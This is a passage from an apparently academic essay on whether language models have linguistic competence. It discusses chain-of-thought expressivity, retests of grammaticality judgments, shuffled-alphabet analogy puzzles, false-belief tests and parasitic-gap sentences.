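He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied what remains when the chain is missing. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it:

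$$\text{ceiling}_n = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\big[C(x) = y(x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a random problem of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is its right answer, and *C* ranges over all computations with a fixed number of layers and a limited size. He and colleagues proved that a transformer without the contents of its chain cannot exceed this ceiling, no matter how engineers train it.

One of their tasks amounts to following a series of rearrangements of five objects and giving the overall result. There are 60 possible results, and for long series the ceiling is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When He and colleagues erased the running results, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of larger reasoning models fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points without their chains.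 Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its words and word pieces reduced it as much as erasing the chain did.

A defender of Katzir could reply that extra steps turn the model into a more powerful system, so its success is not evidence about the system that failed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) give this reply a mathematical basis in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They worked out how what an idealised transformer can compute depends on the number of steps it may write before answering a problem of length *n*.

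| Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | A fairly small class of problems, which probably excludes some that require tracking a changing state |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any problem that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can solve |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

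Writing out a chain of intermediate steps increases a language model's power, just as pencil and paper increase a person's. Miller and Chomsky did not count extra working space as extra competence, because the stored grammar stays the same. A model's weights also stay the same however long the chain becomes, and the model writes the chain itself, so it receives no further instruction. Anyone who counts a model with a chain as a different system should say the same of a person with pencil and paper, and would then lose the distinction between competence and performance in humans too.

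The argument only works when the same model is compared with more and less room to reason, because a newer model that outperforms GPT-3.5 may simply know more. The competence may also be narrower than it sounds. In the rearrangement task, the model cannot reach the answer in a single pass, so its competence is a method for working the answer out.

Katzir's claim that extra time does not help language models is therefore false of current models, at least in mathematics. The claim is harder to test in grammar, because newer models seldom fail on centre-embedded sentences. Katzir himself noted in 2026 that there was no evidence that these sentences are difficult for models.

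### Must the mechanism be human?

Some critics would not accept even a perfect score as evidence of competence. Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote "The False Promise of ChatGPT" for *The New York Times* in 2023. Millière and Rathkopf cite the essay as an example of the view that language models lack real knowledge of syntax because they succeed through statistics about which word follows which rather than through hierarchical rules. Chomsky has told Millière that in principle the models can "tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything".

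Millière and Rathkopf call one form of this reasoning "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. They ask the reader to imagine a model that has learned a method of addition that works for all numbers but differs from the one people use. It would be odd to deny that the model can add.

The charge succeeds against the claim that models have no linguistic competence, but it is weaker against the claim that they lack human competence. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, whose argument Millière discusses, points out that two systems can behave alike but compute differently, so a model's success need not reveal the rules in a speaker's head. Linguists who want to explain the human mind have good reason to care about that difference.

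Futrell and Mahowald's article drew 25 commentaries, many of them critical, and they replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They attribute much of the opposition to the faulty inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. Children learn from sounds, they point out, yet nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds. They also cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", even though a rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun would have fitted the training text equally well and favoured "are".

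The commentator Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asked why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. He compared sharks, which find prey by sensing electricity, with dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a dolphin scientist would learn a great deal from a shark, including which parts of the dolphin's method are dispensable. This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't resolve Resnik's doubt that models and people share a mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald conceded that models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do, but added that anyone who demands a circuit that implements a rule exactly will not find one in a brain either.

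Futrell and Mahowald also disputed the tests that critics use. Murphy and colleagues had asked models to pretend that "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, though professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues wanted and added a caveat about how the verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald put little weight on a single prompt, and they say a model need not pass such a test to count as knowing grammar, since many people would fail it.

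### Can hidden competence excuse any failure?

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under fair conditions, meaning conditions in which no auxiliary factor interferes. This definition is open to the objection that if every error might be due to some performance constraint, nothing could ever show that a model lacks an ability. A defender could decide after each failure which factors were auxiliary and never be shown wrong. Millière and Rathkopf partly limit this by requiring that an added demand make performance worse and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

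In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) add that the excuse has to explain the failure better than a missing ability would. Their example is the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception.

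That explanation can be tested on cases other than the original error. A model that can count should do better when the letters arrive one at a time, and it should have similar trouble with other words whose letters it receives in clumps. If it still miscounted separated letters, the explanation would fail. A claim of hidden competence is testable if its defender names the constraint beforehand, predicts which change will remove the error, and accepts that the claim is doubtful if the error remains. The change might instead remove the error by supplying the missing knowledge. One way to check is to make the same change for a model known to lack that knowledge, which should still fail.

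Millière and Rathkopf would also look inside the model when behaviour leaves the cause unclear. Researchers have to intervene on any promising mechanism they find there, because they can sometimes detect information in a network that the network hardly uses. If one mechanism is interfering with a sound method, disabling that mechanism should restore the right answers, and disabling the method as well should make them disappear again.

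## What happens when language models are tested in a different way?

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers reported several failures of language models that other researchers then blamed on the test. The second set of researchers retested the models after changing the prompt, the answer format or the tools available to the model. A critic could object to each change on the grounds that it gave the model the knowledge being tested, rather than revealing that the model already had it.

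### A few examples before the test

In "The keys that the man holds are...", a model has to match "holds" to "man" and "are" to "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) compared the probabilities that four sizes of GPT-2 gave to the right and wrong form of each verb, so guessing would score 50%. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are...". When a singular subject stood between two plural nouns, as it does here, the models chose "hold" over "holds" more often than not. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject.

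People also find the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance in an earlier experiment in Italian. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers are poor at processing one structure inside another.

Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the people had received instructions and the models had not. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes how Lampinen retested two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), after putting either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people on almost every structure. Both improved with eight examples.

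The examples might have taught the models the task, but Lampinen answered that two examples contain less information than the instructions given to people. If the examples count as teaching, so do the instructions, and the human scores are no better evidence of prior competence than the models' scores. He also reexamined the human results, and Millière reports that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after training.

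This is a good argument that the comparison is species-fair, but it doesn't establish what the models knew before the prompt. Two sentences can hardly teach English agreement from nothing, though they might show a model which noun to attend to. The gain from two examples to eight could mean that the models learned from the examples or that the examples helped them use what they already knew. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

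The human advantage has since disappeared. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen (2025), who argue that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a long stretch of preceding text. If so, memory now limits the people in this comparison more than the models.

### Asking about grammar

In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported that three language models could not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical English. They tested the models on 80 sentences with a metalinguistic prompt, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", and the models tended to answer yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues retested the same material in two ways.

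They first turned the sentences into minimal pairs and measured the probability each model gave to each sentence. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for centre embedding, where people scored 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities also predicted human judgments of individual sentences. The higher a sentence's surprisal (that is, the lower its probability) compared with its partner's, the fewer people accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, two GPT-3 models.

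The second retest kept the question but changed the answer format. Dentella and colleagues had let the models reply freely, while people had to press one of two keys. Hu and colleagues gave four models the prompt that people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. But davinci2 and davinci3 remained near chance, even though the probabilities they assigned followed human judgments closely. The open-ended format therefore explains davinci3's bias but not its inaccuracy. Its answers were probably inaccurate because it registered grammar better than it could report on it, which Chomsky also thought was true of speakers.

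Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted it. Dentella and colleagues had attributed such human errors to performance factors, but Hu and colleagues saw them as real differences between speakers.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) cites a published reply to Hu and colleagues titled "Applying different evaluation standards to humans vs. Large Language Models overestimates AI performance". This criticism has some merit for the minimal pairs, because people judged one sentence at a time while the models had the benefit of a comparison. It has much less merit for the other retest, where people and models got the same question and the same two answers.

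Newer results complicate the case for using probabilities. In 2026 Jang and colleagues, whose work Lappin also describes, compared models' ratings of sentences with people's. Machine translation had introduced flaws into some of the sentences. When InternVL3-8B was prompted for ratings, they correlated with people's at 0.88, while its probabilities, adjusted for features such as length, reached only 0.72. Probabilities did better for llava-1.5, which had not been trained to follow prompts. Its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39, but its probabilities did about as well as those of the other models.

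### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the students overall.

GPT-3 might have been reciting patterns from its training text. To test this, *Response* (2023) shuffled the alphabet, which made the puzzles unlikely to have appeared in that text. GPT-3 did worse on these puzzles. In early 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also found that models did worse with a shuffled alphabet than with the normal one.

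Suppose the new alphabet begins *x l k w b f z t n j r*, and "x l k w" becomes "x l k f". To find what "f z t n" becomes, the solver has to notice that the last letter moved two places along the new alphabet, from w to f, and then move n two places to r, which gives "f z t r".

1. Notice that only the last letter has changed, from *w* to *f*.
2. Find the distance between them in the new alphabet, which is two places (*w*, *b*, *f*).
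3. Move two places on from *n*, which gives *r*.
4. Answer "f z t r".

A solver who mistakenly goes back to the ordinary alphabet at the third step will answer "f z t p", and one who miscounts by a place may answer "f z t j". Both have understood the analogy, but neither gets credit on a test that scores only the final answer.

Webb and colleagues made a similar point in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They suggested that the models' difficulty was with counting, and let GPT-4 write and run code to find the position of each letter. GPT-4 then did roughly as well as people, and significantly better than it did without the code.

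The code works much like pencil and paper. It gives the positions of the letters, but GPT-4 still has to discover the rule and apply it. Whether the retest shows that GPT-4 can reason by analogy depends partly on whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of that ability. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also asked models for the letter just before or just after a given one in the shuffled alphabet. If a model can do this but still fails puzzles that require a single step, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failure. It remains a plausible explanation for failures on puzzles with longer steps, because the check doesn't show that a model can count two places. These experiments involved GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current models.

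### What a story character believes

In a false-belief test, the test-taker predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) to support its point about answer formats. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a model's probabilities depend heavily on wording, but they measured only probabilities, so their experiment cannot show a gap between those probabilities and the model's answers.

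Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 stories. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either sees her move them or doesn't. The story ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the..." or "Ed goes to get the keys from the...", and the model's answer is whichever of "hall" and "study" it assigns the higher probability. The results below are for two sizes of OLMo 2 before any training to follow instructions. The researchers found no sign of the test stories in OLMo 2's training text, which its developers publish.

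| What Ed saw | Verb at the end | Correct, 13 billion parameters | Correct, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the move | goes | 54% | 83% |
| Not the move | thinks | 94% | 98% |
| The move | goes | 90% | 75% |
| The move | thinks | 19% | 35% |

Even when Ed has watched the keys move, the verb "thinks" leads both models to predict that he is mistaken. A researcher who used only the classic story with "thinks" would miss this error and credit them with an excellent grasp of false belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a pattern from ordinary speech, in which people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be false and "knows" when it is true.

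They tested this by intervening on a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. They calculated how its internal activity differed between "thinks" and "goes" endings, then subtracted that difference while it processed other stories. This raised accuracy on "thinks" endings when Ed had seen the move and lowered it when he had not. The association with "thinks" therefore caused some of the model's errors and some of its successes. This resembles interference, one of Millière and Rathkopf's three performance constraints. But to excuse the errors as interference, someone would have to find a sound underlying method of tracking beliefs, and the experiment did not isolate one.

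Measuring probabilities straight after the story also prevents reasoning models from reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) let GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini write a chain of thought before answering. All four got full marks on the classic test. They then received new stories with the kinds of alteration that GPT-3 had failed on in 2023.

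In one altered test, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the experimenters asked "Why?", Claude corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there. The question added no facts, though it may have hinted at a mistake. Across five of the seven kinds of alteration, Claude earned 70% of the available marks without reasoning and 100% with it. Because both scores come from the same model, this is good evidence that limited computation caused the errors. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning made the models more reliable, not that it gave them a new kind of social understanding.

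On the other two kinds of alteration, every model except GPT-5 scored zero, with or without reasoning, and GPT-5 earned half the marks on one kind and none on the other. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he returns, since nothing hides it. In its reasoning, Claude labelled the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's reasoning can be explained at least as well by a habit of treating any similar story as the familiar test.

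### A failure that no prompt explains

Katzir's strongest evidence comes from sentences with gaps. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" stands for the missing object of "with". When "and" joins two clauses after such a word, both need a gap:

- "I know who Ann praised and Bill criticised yesterday"
- "I know who Ann praised and Bill criticised Tom yesterday"

The second sentence is ungrammatical because "Tom" fills the gap in the second clause. A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to "yesterday" than to "Tom" after "criticised".

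*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tested seven models on this rule and a related one. The smallest training set was speech to children, about as much as a child hears in ten months. The largest, for GPT-j, would take a person more than 36,000 years to hear. The models did not come close to human knowledge of the two rules. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 pairs of sentences with joined clauses, and the models mostly gave the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. Both studies compared probabilities, so a confusing question cannot explain the results.

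One model improved considerably when Lan and colleagues retrained it on text with extra examples of both constructions. This suggests that it had not known the rules and that its original training text contained too little evidence for them. Lan and colleagues also concluded that if ordinary language contains so little evidence, children who learn the rules must be born with some bias towards them.

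Even direct measurement can use bad sentences, however. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, retested GPT-2 on the related rule, which concerns parasitic gaps. One of the original sentences was "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon". It has a gap after "talking to" and another after "annoy", and it is hard to read partly because "John's" looks like "John is". A model passes if it finds "soon" less surprising than "you" after "annoy". The surprisal of a word *w* in a context *C* is

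$$S(w \mid C) = -\log_2 P(w \mid C)$$

If "you" has a probability of 1/4 and "soon" 1/8, their surprisals are 2 and 3, and the model fails. But "annoy" usually has an object, which favours "you" whatever the rest of the sentence contains. To allow for this, a more lenient criterion requires only that "who" shift the model towards "soon". Suppose that in "I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy...", which has no "who", "you" still has a surprisal of 2 but "soon" has 6. Adding "who" then reduces the preference for "you" from 4 to 1, so the model passes.

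| Sentences | Number of sets | Prefers the gap | Shifts towards the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues' originals | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Without the ambiguous "John's talking to" type | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New sentences, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon" | 10 | 60% | 80% |

GPT-2 was evidently sensitive to "who" even when it made the wrong choice. But removing the ambiguous sentences hardly helped, and the large improvement came from ten new sets with a simpler structure. Pistotti and colleagues did not retest joined clauses, so the earlier failure on those still stands.

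Newer and larger models also have gaps in their grammar. Llama-3 70B scores 84% on a standard collection of minimal pairs but only 49.6% on one pattern, which includes pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen". Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, and it scored 37.2% on this pattern. They then trained an identical model after replacing 1% of the text with passages that included the pattern, and it scored 78.9%. About 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. The same change helped with eight of the nine patterns they tried, so for those eight, the small model's design allowed it to learn more than ordinary text had taught it.

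### Correct answers without competence

Researchers can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) examines models that correctly answer the questions people would use to check understanding of a concept but do not grasp the concept. The name refers to villages that consist only of façades. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly defines an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then fails to apply it in ways that no person who knew the definition would.

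If a person can define a rhyme scheme, they probably understand it, because people seldom learn the definition without also being able to follow the scheme. A model's definition is weaker evidence, because the model may have read it thousands of times and could be repeating it. Someone could still argue that the model understands the scheme but cannot tell which words rhyme, so its failure to follow the scheme is a performance constraint. If so, the model should succeed when the prompt lists the rhyming words, and should fail at other tasks that depend on rhyme.

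High scores can mislead even when a model is tested on the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did much worse when the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions and found it full of streets that could not exist.
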